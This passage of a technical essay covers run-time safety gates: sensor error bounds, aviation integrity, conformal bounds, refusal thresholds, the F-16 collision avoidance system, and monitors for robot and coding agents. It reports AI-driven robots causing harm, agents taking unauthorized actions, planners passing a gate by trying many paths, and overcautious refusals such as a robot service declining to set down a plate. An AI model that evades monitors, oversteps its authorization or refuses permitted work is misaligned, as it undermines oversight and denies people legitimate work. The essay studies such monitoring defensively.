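where ĥ is the value computed from the reading. With a reading of 1.05 m and a speed of 1.2 m/s, ĥ is 0.60. Continuing at that speed for 0.1 s lowers it to 0.48, which just meets the original condition at λ = 0.2. With ε = 0.15 m, the requirement rises to 0.51, so the robot has to slow to about 1.16 m/s.

The gate applies the worst case to the whole condition because treating the errors in the present and next values of h as independent would make it too strict. It would then combine the most optimistic present value with the most pessimistic next one, which cannot occur together, and require ĥ(next) to be at least 0.75. Even full braking only keeps ĥ at 0.60, so the robot would stop unnecessarily.

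Errors in other quantities also shift h. If h changes by at most L per unit of error in the state, an error of ε shifts h by at most L·ε. For the robot's speed, L is about v/a, so a speed error of 0.05 m/s shifts h by roughly 4 cm at 1.2 m/s and 8 cm at 2.4 m/s.

When noise pushes ĥ below ε, no command can satisfy the robust condition. The robot is still safe if the gate then brakes fully, because full braking keeps the true h constant. But the induction behind the guarantee requires the error to stay within ε in every cycle, so a bound that usually holds is not enough. Civil aviation has put more work into establishing such bounds than any other field.

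### Protection levels in aircraft navigation

An aircraft landing by satellite navigation needs an estimate of how wrong its calculated position might be. Ground stations at precisely known locations measure the errors in GPS signals, and geostationary satellites broadcast corrections along with data on how reliable those corrections are. The American system is WAAS, and the European one is EGNOS.

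The aircraft's receiver uses these data to compute a protection level, an upper bound on its position error. It compares this with an alert limit, the largest error the approach allows. If the protection level exceeds the limit, the receiver declares the service unavailable. This is a run-time gate whose metric is the uncertainty of a measurement. The receiver can't compare the actual error with the limit because nobody on board knows the true position.

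The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the requirements. ICAO's *Annex 10* (2018) gives these values for a type of approach with vertical guidance called APV-I:

| Quantity | Meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Error that the system stays within 95% of the time | 16 m horizontal, 20 m vertical |
| Alert limit | Largest error allowed without a warning | 40 m horizontal, 50 m vertical |
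| Integrity risk | Probability of an error beyond the limit without a timely warning | At most 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Time to alert | Longest allowed delay before the warning | 10 s |
| Continuity risk | Probability of losing the service during the operation | At most 8 in a million per 15 s |
| Availability | Share of time in which the service is usable | 99% to 99.999%, depending on need |

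Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines integrity as the trust that users can place in the information, including timely warnings when they should not use it. Accuracy describes ordinary errors and integrity concerns rare large ones, so a system can meet its accuracy requirement and still fail its integrity requirement. If vertical errors were Gaussian and 95% of them were within 20 m, the chance of an error over 50 m at any given moment would be about one in a million. That is already about five times the risk allowed for a whole aircraft approach, and real errors can be more extreme than a Gaussian curve predicts.

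The time to alert allows for the delay in detecting an error. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* defines it as the longest permitted time between the error exceeding the protection level and the alarm reaching the user. At an approach speed of 70 m/s, an aircraft covers 700 m in the 10 seconds allowed for APV-I. ICAO allows 6 seconds for the more demanding Category I approach and 5 minutes for cruising flight, where the horizontal alert limit is measured in kilometres.

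High integrity requires a protection level far above the usual error. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026), from the US aviation regulator, covers the last three months of 2025. At Barrow in Alaska, 95% of vertical errors were below 2.0 m, but the vertical protection level that covered 99% of the period was 33.7 m. Approaches down to a decision height of 200 feet require this level to be below 35 m, and the service for them was available 98.93% of the time. The service with a 50 m limit was available 99.46% of the time. An aircraft refused service at Barrow was probably within a few metres of its computed position, but the receiver could not establish this with enough confidence.

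The 35 m limit also shows how engineers decide what a margin covers. ICAO's *Amendment No. 85 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2010) describes an analysis in which satellite guidance had a constant bias of 35 m, high or low, throughout the final approach. The aircraft still cleared obstacles adequately, partly because its decision altitude came from an independent barometric altimeter. But the analysis considered only obstacle clearance and bias-like errors.

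In limited trials, errors below 15 m consistently gave acceptable touchdowns, but larger ones could greatly increase the crew's workload and leave the aircraft descending unusually fast near the runway. A protection level just under 35 m therefore doesn't rule out a bad landing. ICAO calls for a safety analysis before any system uses a limit above 10 m, and gives extra conditions that can manage this risk. The probability of a vertical error above 10 m should be less than one in 10 million without a fault, and the probability of an error above 15 m should be less than one in 100,000 under system failure conditions. The safety of the receiver's comparison therefore depends partly on evidence about errors that the receiver doesn't check.

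### Misleading information and unavailability

Engineers assess these systems afterwards at sites whose exact positions they know. The Stanford diagram plots the actual error on the horizontal axis against the protection level on the vertical axis. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, define the outcomes that it separates. With an alert limit of 50 m, they work out like this:

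| Actual error | Protection level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 30 m | Normal operation |
| 5 m | 60 m | Unavailable |
| 40 m | 30 m | Misleading information |
| 60 m | 30 m | Hazardously misleading information |

The gate makes a false refusal when the service is unavailable but the error is only 5 m. It makes a false permit when the error is 60 m and the protection level is 30 m. With the same protection level, an error of 40 m is still within the alert limit, but it shows that the protection level was wrong, and the same fault could produce a larger error next time. Points below the diagonal, where the error exceeds the protection level, therefore matter even when no aircraft was in danger. An outage, by contrast, deprives aircraft of guidance without giving them false guidance. EGNOS had an outage in October 2025, and ESSP's *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026) maps availability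 both with and without five days of that month.

It takes a very long record without failures to show that dangerous errors are rare enough. Flying magazine reports that WAAS has had no recorded case of hazardously misleading information since its public release. But to show with 95% confidence that the risk of such information is below 2 in 10 million per approach, engineers would need about 15 million independent approaches without a failure. At 150 seconds each, those approaches would take a single receiver 71 years. Engineers therefore also have to list the faults and atmospheric conditions that could mislead a receiver and show by analysis that the protection level covers each of them.

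The record can also hide weaknesses, because test stations usually compute their position from every satellite in view. Good signals can then mask an error in a bad one, but an aircraft that has lost some of the good signals would not have this protection. Tossaint and colleagues recomputed the position for every combination of at least four satellites. On one day in the Canary Islands, the ordinary diagram for an EGNOS test system showed no misleading information, but a very large number of the smaller combinations produced it. The operational EGNOS signal passed the stricter test at all the monitored European sites for more than three months in 2006.

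The same test would suit other gates. An error bound that holds for a robot with two cameras and a laser might not hold after one camera fails. If the robot is allowed to keep working in that condition, engineers have to check the bound separately for it.

### Bounding the error of a learned metric

A neural network that estimates clearance from camera images has no physical error model to analyse. Split conformal prediction instead derives a bound from examples. Engineers split their data in two, train the network on one part and use the other for calibration. For each of the n calibration examples, they measure the true clearance by other means and subtract it from the network's estimate. A positive error is a dangerous overestimate. They then choose a tolerated failure rate α, sort the errors and take the bound

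q = the k-th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The gate subtracts q, the kth smallest error among the examples, from every new estimate. With 999 examples and α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.12 m, an estimate of 1.05 m becomes 0.93 m, and the gate blocks a robot that needs 0.95 m.

To prove this, suppose the new case is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that reordering all n + 1 cases would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The proof does not require Gaussian errors or a good network, but a bad network makes q larger, so the gate refuses more often.

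Small values of α need a lot of data. If k is greater than n, no calibration error is large enough to serve as the bound, so the method needs at least 99 examples for α = 1%. Matching the failure rate of 2 in 10 million allowed for an aircraft approach would take about five million examples. The problem is worse for a barrier function, because a 1% failure rate at ten decisions a second means an average of 360 failures an hour. Adding up the risks of each decision, α would have to be about 3 in 10 million to keep the chance of any failure in an hour below 1%.

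Engineers can try to extrapolate from the largest errors they have seen by fitting a curve to the tail of the error distribution. *Certifiable State Integrity* cautions that a threshold set this way is a fitted operating point and does not certify a false-alarm rate, because it depends on how well the curve fits and whether operating conditions match those of calibration.

Conformal prediction also guarantees a failure rate only on average over all cases. Suppose 95% of a robot's decisions are in well-lit aisles, where the bound fails 0.5% of the time, and 5% are in dark ones, where it fails 10.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is the guaranteed 1%, but a worker in a dark aisle has far less protection. Engineers can calibrate separately for each kind of aisle if they know which differences matter and have enough examples of each.

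### How a gate breaks its own error bound

Exchangeability is much harder to defend as an assumption for a machine that acts on its estimates than for a batch of photographs drawn at random from one collection. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes how a robot's actions change both its surroundings and the observations it uses for later decisions. A gate decides which of those actions happen, so installing one changes the data the robot collects.

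Suppose engineers calibrate the camera while a careful human drives the robot and stays three metres from every pallet. If the gate later lets the robot come within one metre, where a pallet's edges are outside the image, the errors measured during calibration don't represent the errors at that distance. He and Schumann found a similar gap in a training set made by taxiing down the runway from different starting points. The set would not cover an aircraft entering the runway halfway along.

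The bound can fail even if the surroundings stay the same, because the gate selects actions by their estimates. It permits actions with high clearance estimates, and high estimates are more likely to be overestimates. The guarantee is that at most a fraction α of all proposed actions have an error above q. Among permitted actions, the share can be as high as α divided by the fraction permitted. If α is 1% and the gate permits one action in five, up to 5% of permitted actions could have errors above q.

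Repeated attempts by the planner make this worse. If it proposes 50 paths and the errors are independent, the chance that the network overestimates the clearance of at least one path by more than q is about 39%. A planner that searches for a path with a high estimate will tend to find that one. It needs no information about the gate to do this, since it can try many paths and keep whichever passes.

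Engineers can collect new calibration data while the gate is running, but each change to the threshold or the planner can alter the distribution again. *Certifiable State Integrity* notes that weighted and adaptive versions of conformal prediction relax the assumption under suitable conditions. Adaptive versions typically enlarge the bound after it fails, so the system must learn the true value soon after each decision. A robot can check an estimated distance this way as it drives closer, but it can't wait for feedback about a collision. The paper therefore recommends a separate monitor that rejects situations unlike those for which engineers validated the models, and says the monitor's thresholds need their own tests.

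### When a safety score stops meaning what it did

A learned safety score is harder to check than a distance, since no instrument measures the true probability of harm. Engineers can only check the score's calibration over many actions. If the score is calibrated, 90% of the actions that receive 0.9 turn out to be safe.

Calibration can fail when conditions change, even if the model distinguishes safe from unsafe actions as well as before. Suppose that in testing, 5% of all actions were unsafe, but 10% of those that scored 0.9 were. A score of 0.9 therefore raised the odds that an action was unsafe from 1:19 to 1:9, a factor of 19/9. Now suppose that 20% of the proposed actions at a new site are unsafe, and that the model scores each kind of action as it did in testing. The same factor raises the odds from 1:4 to 19:36, so an action that scores 0.9 at the new site has about a 35% chance of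 being unsafe.

Engineers can correct this shift if they know the new rate of unsafe actions. They can't correct the scores so easily when the model also becomes worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, for instance because of new objects or bad lighting. Such a loss can be uneven, as with the runway networks, each of which is better than the other in part of the range. He and Schumann map where each network performs well and have a monitor switch between them, or to a conventional fallback if neither is good enough. Their evidence comes from simulation and concerns position estimates, which are easier to verify than safety scores.

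Their method also concentrates tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where a gate's accuracy matters most. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the results would overstate the error rate in ordinary use, and a conformal bound computed from them without reweighting would lose its usual guarantee.

Once the gate is running, the operator sees the outcomes of permitted actions but not of refused ones, because those never happen. The operator can therefore use observed outcomes to recalibrate scores above the threshold, but needs simulation or supervised trials to check whether the gate is refusing too many safe actions.

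## Setting the threshold: missed hazards against lost work

A stricter threshold lets fewer harmful actions through but stops more harmless ones. Unless the metric separates the two perfectly, whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many false refusals to accept for each false permit prevented.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose the gate has an estimate p of the probability that an action will cause harm. Permitting the action has an expected cost of p·C_harm. Refusing it costs C_refusal if the action was harmless, which has a probability of 1 − p, and nothing if it was harmful. Permitting is therefore cheaper when

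p·C_harm < (1 − p)·C_refusal

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p < C_refusal / (C_refusal + C_harm)

The limit depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a needless stop costs a warehouse 20 cents of lost work and a crushed pallet costs $200, the crushed pallet costs 1,000 times as much as the stop, and the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

This limit determines the margin for a gate that measures distance. The warehouse robot needs 0.95 m of clearance, and its sensor has a standard error of 0.05 m. If the error is Gaussian and unbiased, and any shortfall counts as harm, a limit of 0.001 corresponds to 3.1 standard errors, so the gate should require a reading of about 1.10 m. A cost ratio of 10,000 would add only 3 cm. A rough estimate of the costs is therefore good enough here, though the estimate's accuracy would matter more if large errors were more common than a Gaussian predicts.

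Damage caused by the stop itself is easy to overlook. If one emergency stop in 10,000 topples a load worth $5,000, that adds an expected 50 cents to the cost of each stop, which is more than the lost work costs, and raises the limit to about 0.0035. Injuries and deaths have no agreed price, and regulators usually limit their probability directly, as the aviation rules on integrity risk do.

The estimate of p also has to be accurate near the limit. If the estimate is 0.0005 but the true value is 0.005, the gate permits an action it should refuse, even though the error is less than half a percentage point. To show with 95% confidence that actions scoring just under the limit cause harm less than once in 1,000, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 of them in a row without harm. If p is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01, the gate should use the average, about 0.005, and refuse.

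A calibrated estimate can still be too vague to be useful. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models estimated whether software patches were bad, and ordinary code accepted or rejected each patch by applying a threshold to the estimate. When the threshold treated wrongly accepting a patch as no more harmful than wrongly rejecting one, the system accepted 58–68% of patches. When it treated wrongly accepting a patch as ten times as harmful, every version of the system rejected every patch. Vaughan considers this the correct result for a reviewer that can't tell good patches from bad ones well enough. At a ratio of ten, the gate accepts a patch only if its estimated probability of being bad is below 1/11, or about 9%. If 30% of patches were bad, the reviewer would have to identify patches with less than a quarter of the average odds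 of being bad before the gate could accept any.

The rule applies to each action separately, so it doesn't limit the total risk. It allows a thousand actions that each carry a 0.001 risk, which cause one accident on average, because a thousand needless refusals would be as bad as that accident. This is reasonable if an accident only crushes a pallet, but an operator who would be ruined by a single accident needs a gate that tracks the risk already taken. The rule also fails when individually harmless actions add up to a harmful one, as when an agent sends out a confidential file one line at a time.

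### Why most refusals can be needless

Suppose a software agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The gate stops 95% of the harmful actions and refuses 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Permitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Harmless | 98,901 | 999 | 99,900 |

The gate classifies about 99% of the actions correctly, but only 95 of its 1,094 refusals, or about 9%, are justified. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that the 1% refused by mistake far outnumber the harmful actions refused. The justified share of refusals would rise to 49% if one action in 100 were harmful, and fall below 1% if one in 10,000 were.

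A gate that makes ten needless refusals for every justified one is not necessarily too strict. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 proposed actions are harmful, and that permitting a harmful action is as bad as 1,000 needless refusals. Measured in needless refusals, the loss is 100,000 from permitting everything and 99,900 from refusing everything. With the gate, the loss is 5,999, of which 5,000 comes from the five harmful actions that pass and 999 from needless refusals.

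Making this gate stricter could even be worthwhile. Catching 99 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 95 would prevent harm equivalent to 4,000 needless refusals. The change would therefore be justified as long as the gate refused no more than about 5% of harmless actions. At that rate, only 2% of its refusals would be correct.

### Refusals over a long task

Even a low false refusal rate can interrupt many long tasks, because the agent has to pass the gate at every step. If the rate is 1% per step and refusals are independent, a 50-step task has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of finishing without a needless refusal. For 95% of such tasks to finish without one, the rate would have to be about 0.1% per step, which is harder to achieve when several checks run on each action.

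If one of these refusals comes at the last step and throws away the whole task, it loses about 50 times as much work as repeating one step. If harm counts as 1,000 times as bad as repeating a step, the cost rule would then raise the limit from 0.1% to almost 5%, so the gate would be most lenient when the agent had the most work to lose.

Refusals should be easy to recover from, so that the gate can stay strict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that gives the company's coding agent a reason for each refusal, so that the agent can look for a safer method. The agent can then usually recover from a false refusal with one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

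### How needless refusals weaken a gate

If a gate refuses too many safe actions, people can loosen it or switch it off. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that operators of small aircraft often ignore or disable terrain warnings that go off unnecessarily. The paper cites the continuing rate of crashes into terrain as evidence that such systems are ineffective.

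Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to run a command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with these requests turned off. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% have written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Most of these rules are very broad. About 5% of users allow any command, and another 43% allow programs that can run almost anything.

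OpenAI has found the same habits among users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustration with approval requests leads users to turn off the restrictions or write overly permissive rules. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

These requests are interruptions rather than refusals, and some people would turn off any check for convenience. An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence of fatigue. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than they would in their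 own projects, and Anthropic published the result while promoting an automatic replacement for the requests. Even so, the decline within the study suggests that frequent requests make people less careful.

The cost rule can include the risk that needless refusals lead the operator to switch off the gate. In the example with 100,000 actions, the gate's benefit equals the work lost to about 94,000 needless refusals. Suppose each needless refusal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the operator switch the gate off for the next 100,000 actions. The expected loss from each one is then about 94 in protection, plus the 1 in work. This would raise the limit on p from 0.1% to almost 9%. Nobody has measured that 1 in 1,000 chance, but even a small risk of losing the gate can outweigh the work lost to a refusal.

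### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force had to avoid this problem with the F-16's automatic recovery system. Singletary and colleagues describe ground collisions as the leading cause of death in the F-16, partly because hard turns can make pilots black out or lose their sense of direction. The system entered service in November 2014, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), which reports a consensus that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive".

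In practice, this means waiting until almost the last moment and then pulling up hard. LeClair and colleagues, whose team had tested the systems of the F-16 and F-35, say the system must wait as long as it can while still avoiding enough collisions. They define an activation as warranted when the pilot has very little time left to react, but before a manual recovery would take exceptional skill or overload the aircraft. An alert pilot who intended to recover would normally have started by then. The system can therefore, without measuring anything about the pilot, distinguish one flying low on purpose from one who is unconscious.

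The strength of the recovery determines how long the system can wait. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and a constant 200 m/s loses about 134 m of height in a 5 g recovery and about 513 m in a 2 g one, if the pull begins at once. It is descending at 100 m/s, so the gentler recovery has to begin nearly four seconds earlier, when a pilot might still be planning to pull up. This is a problem for small civilian aircraft, whose autopilots generally command less than 2 g. LeClair and colleagues found in flight tests that a choice of several escape routes may allow a gentler recovery without many needless activations. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* suggests at least three: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

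Designers of these systems rank their requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the system's purpose but its lowest priority. FAA VAIL Project explains that the system does nothing if there is doubt that a collision is imminent or that intervening would help. For example, it shuts itself off when it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because a pull-up while inverted would fly the aircraft into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements for the F-16 system that also forbid activation during landing, aerial refuelling or very slow flight, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose the level of protection or turn the system off.

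This order makes sense for an aircraft with a capable pilot. Nearly every flight is safe without the system, so a small rate of harmful activations could cancel out its benefit. LeClair and colleagues measure the overall effect with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (unpreventable + unresolved + induced collisions) / collisions without the system

Unpreventable collisions are those the system cannot handle, unresolved ones happen despite its attempts to prevent them, and induced ones are those it causes. If 100 collisions would happen without the system, and 5 unpreventable, 3 unresolved and 2 induced ones happen with it, the ratio is 0.10. A ratio below 1 means that the system prevents more collisions than it causes, but the ratio counts all collisions equally. LeClair and colleagues want induced collisions to be rarer than failed rescues because induced collisions endanger people who were safe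 before the system intervened.

Their proposed limits for small civilian aircraft reflect this:

| Event | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Needless activation, cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 1 in 1,000 |
| Needless activation, continuous low flight in mountains | 1 in 10 |
| Failure to prevent a collision | 1 in 1,000 |
| Faulty activation that creates a risk of collision, near airports | 1 in 10,000 |
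| Faulty activation that creates a risk of collision, en route | 1 in 100,000 |

The Federal Aviation Administration sponsored this work but has not adopted the limits as policy. Confirming them would take a great deal of flying. The team's test campaign lasted 61.3 hours, so even if it had produced no needless activations, it would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than about once in 20 hours. LeClair and colleagues say engineers will need large numbers of randomized simulations to estimate the failure rates.

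The F-16 system had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023, according to *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023). FAA VAIL Project reports no F-16 accidents of this kind in more than eight years after installation. These figures are strong evidence that a gate can wait until very late to act and still work. However, they don't include the rate of needless activations, so they don't show how close the Air Force came to the best threshold.

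### Safety scores on robot arms

The RoboRisk benchmark of Zhu and colleagues measures both harm and lost work in robots controlled by general-purpose AI models. Its 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks test whether a robot refuses harmful instructions, plans around hazards, responds to sudden events, ignores instructions planted in the scene and remembers facts such as an allergy. Reviewers label each run as harm, safe success, or safe but incomplete. Carrying a knife over someone's hand counts as harm even if no one is hurt. Without gates, harm rates ranged from 9.06% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 76.92% for xAI's Grok 4.7 on a physical robot.

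The LEASH system adds three gates. The first reviews the instruction and the second reviews each action, and both require a safety score above 0.5. The third reviews each gripper opening or pouring movement and requires a score above 0.3. These thresholds cannot be limits on a calibrated probability of safety, because a threshold of 0.5 would then mean that a needless refusal is as bad as harm, and 0.3 would mean that it is more than twice as bad.

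Weighing missed hazards against lost work would also suggest a different order of strictness. A refusal by the first gate ends the task, while refusals by the other two only send the planner back to find another action. The third gate reviews the operations that are hardest to undo, so it should be the strictest. But each gate prompts its model with a different question, so a score of 0.3 from one could be stronger evidence of safety than 0.5 from another. Only testing each gate at several thresholds could show which order is right.

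| Planner | Setting | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 11.23% | 0.00% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulation | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |
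| GPT-6 Astra | Physical robot | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Physical robot | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Physical robot | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Physical robot | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Physical robot | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Harm fell and safe success rose for every planner, but the gates don't account for all of the improvement. LEASH also gives the planner a written safety policy, which the planners in the comparison runs did not have. In simulation, the first gate stopped only about half of the harmful goals, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the ones that got past it. Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to test each component separately, so the effect of the policy alone is unknown. The physical results also come from very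 few runs. Zero harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%.

Some work was also lost despite the rise in safe success. In 29 of the simulated tasks, the instruction itself is harmful, so refusing it counts as a success. On the other 63, GPT-6 Astra's rate of safe success fell from 74.6% to 72.0%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 66.1% to 68.8%. On the memory tasks, both models' rates fell to 48.89%, from 66.67% for GPT-6 Astra and 62.22% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

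The number of needless refusals is unknown for the second and third gates. These gates were right on 98–100% of labelled actions, but refused actions never ran and so had no labels, which means the figure measures only false permits. Each gate call takes about two seconds, so a false refusal may cause little delay if the planner quickly finds another route, but the whole task can fail if the planner gives up.

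The results also illustrate how the number of missed hazards depends on the base rate of unsafe proposals. With the same gates and thresholds, at most two unsafe actions got past either the second or the third gate when GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol was planning. With GPT-6 Luna, which proposed more unsafe actions, at least 25 got past the second gate. An operator who replaces the planner may therefore need a new threshold even if the gate stays the same.

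A robot can have a low harm rate because it does very little. Zhu and colleagues tested the Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, without LEASH on 13 adapted tasks. It caused no harm but achieved only 28.2% safe success, and it refused even to put down a plate after the user had mentioned a peanut allergy. On the physical robot, all the planners except Grok 4.7 declined to move a knife near a mannequin's hand, with or without LEASH, so loosening the gates would not have recovered that work.

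### Error rates in coding agents

Anthropic has published rates for both kinds of error for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reviews only the flagged ones. Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

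| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorized actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false refusals but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then by the cost rule the second stage is worth adding only if allowing a harmful action is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless refusal. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the first stage alone would be better.

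The first stage alone would be very hard to work with. At a false refusal rate of 8.5%, only about 1% of 50-step tasks would finish without a needless refusal, compared with 82% at a rate of 0.4%. The agent would reach its limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions on average. Many users would probably switch such a gate off, which supports Anthropic's decision to add the second stage. The estimate of 17% is uncertain because it rests on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

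Later tests gave different rates. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. The announcement gives no new false refusal rate. Anthropic does report that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the gate is useful. But without knowing how many of those refusals were justified, readers can't tell how often the gate stopped dangerous commands and how often it blocked legitimate work.

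OpenAI's figures for Codex cover only the actions that need permission to leave a restricted environment. Trębacz and colleagues report that the automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of these in a sample of internal use, so at most about 0.9% were false refusals. On artificial cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the reviewer missed 9.7%. This doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier, which missed 17%, because the two companies used different cases.

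BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test of 253 actions, in which auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorized actions and blocked 19.8% of legitimate ones. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, so its results are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use. They suggest, though, that an operator whose agents often work close to forbidden targets should not set a threshold from rates measured on everyday traffic.

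## Latency budgets within the control cycle

The third premise of the safety argument is that the gate's decision takes effect soon enough. Engineers check this with a latency budget, which divides the longest acceptable delay among the steps between measuring and acting.

### A budget for the warehouse robot

Or's stopping formula gives the robot 0.25 s between perceiving and acting. One way to divide this time is:

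| Step | Longest time allowed | Distance covered at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next sample | 100 ms | 12.0 cm |
| Sensing | 60 ms | 7.2 cm |
| Estimating the clearance | 30 ms | 3.6 cm |
| Gate | 10 ms | 1.2 cm |
| Actuation | 50 ms | 6.0 cm |
| Total | 250 ms | 30.0 cm |

The sensor takes a reading every 100 ms, so the first delay in the budget is the wait for the next reading. If a pallet slides into the aisle just after a reading, the robot cannot detect it until the next one. The average wait is 50 ms, but the budget has to cover the worst case of 100 ms.

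The gate takes less time than any other step. Making it ten times faster would save 9 ms and shorten the stopping distance by about 1 cm, while doubling the sampling rate would shorten it by 6 cm. However, sensing, estimation and the gate together already take 100 ms, the whole control period. To sample twice as often, the robot would need faster hardware or would have to start processing each reading before finishing the previous one.

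Steps that run on separate clocks add further delay. If the gate ran every 100 ms but out of step with the estimator, a new estimate could wait up to another 100 ms before the gate used it. Both programs would still meet their own deadlines, so engineers have to measure the delay from end to end.

Tripling the total latency from 250 ms to 750 ms raises the stopping distance from 0.95 m to 1.55 m. If the robot has only 0.95 m of clear floor, it would have to slow from 1.2 m/s to about 0.76 m/s to stop within that distance. Delay therefore reduces availability even when it causes no accidents.

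### Average and worst-case execution times

A program's running time varies from one cycle to the next. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a gate for a smart-home door lock over 60,000 decisions. The gate checks seven conditions, such as whether a sensor has detected the resident within the last 30 seconds. The median decision took 13.7 µs, 95% took no more than 16.9 µs, and 99% took no more than 20.7 µs.

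A gate that makes ten decisions a second would exceed its 95th percentile latency 1,800 times an hour and its 99th percentile latency 360 times an hour, so neither is a safe deadline.

The longest time observed in testing is better evidence, but it isn't a bound either. If none of 60,000 independent test runs takes longer than 1 ms, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 20,000 decisions take longer, which could still mean almost two late decisions an hour. The tests may also miss the slowest case, which might occur only when an unusual input coincides with an interruption from another program.

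A worst-case execution time is an upper bound that engineers derive by analysing the program and the processor. They set a limit on every loop, find the slowest path through the code and add up the longest time each instruction on it can take. A safety claim can rest on this bound if the model of the processor is right and the analysis includes delays caused by other programs. If every step in a chain stays within its bound, the chain stays within the sum of those bounds. The sum of five 95th percentiles doesn't limit the chain's time in this way, because an overloaded processor can slow several steps at once.

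The running time of an optimization program is difficult to bound because the program repeats a calculation until the answer is good enough. The drone gate of de Niza and colleagues had this problem. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) avoids it for an electric motor by solving the optimization problem in advance for every possible input. The solution divides the inputs into 127 regions, each with its own simple formula. While the motor is running, the filter only has to find the right region and evaluate its formula.

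The motor's control period is 150 µs. The filter took between 14.5 and 23.7 µs on average, depending on how early engineers set it to intervene, and its theoretical worst case over all 127 regions is 28.04 µs. Even the worst case leaves almost 122 µs for measuring the currents and setting the voltages. It is at most about twice the average, so budgeting for it takes little extra time from the cycle.

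This method suits small problems, and the motor model has only two state variables. For a simulated chain of five pendulums, which has ten, Wabersich and colleagues solved the problem during operation, which took 3.4 ms on average with a standard deviation of 1.7 ms. That average is well within the control period of 100 ms, but it does not bound the worst case. They also trained a neural network to approximate a filter for steering a car. The network does the same amount of arithmetic every time, which makes its timing predictable, but its errors weaken the safety guarantee, so the car may end up slightly outside the safe set.

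A language model on a remote server has no useful worst-case response time, because its answer may be long and the network or server may be busy. A separate timer can still bound the system's delay by starting the fallback whenever the answer is late. The safety claim then depends on the timer and the fallback rather than on the model's response time.

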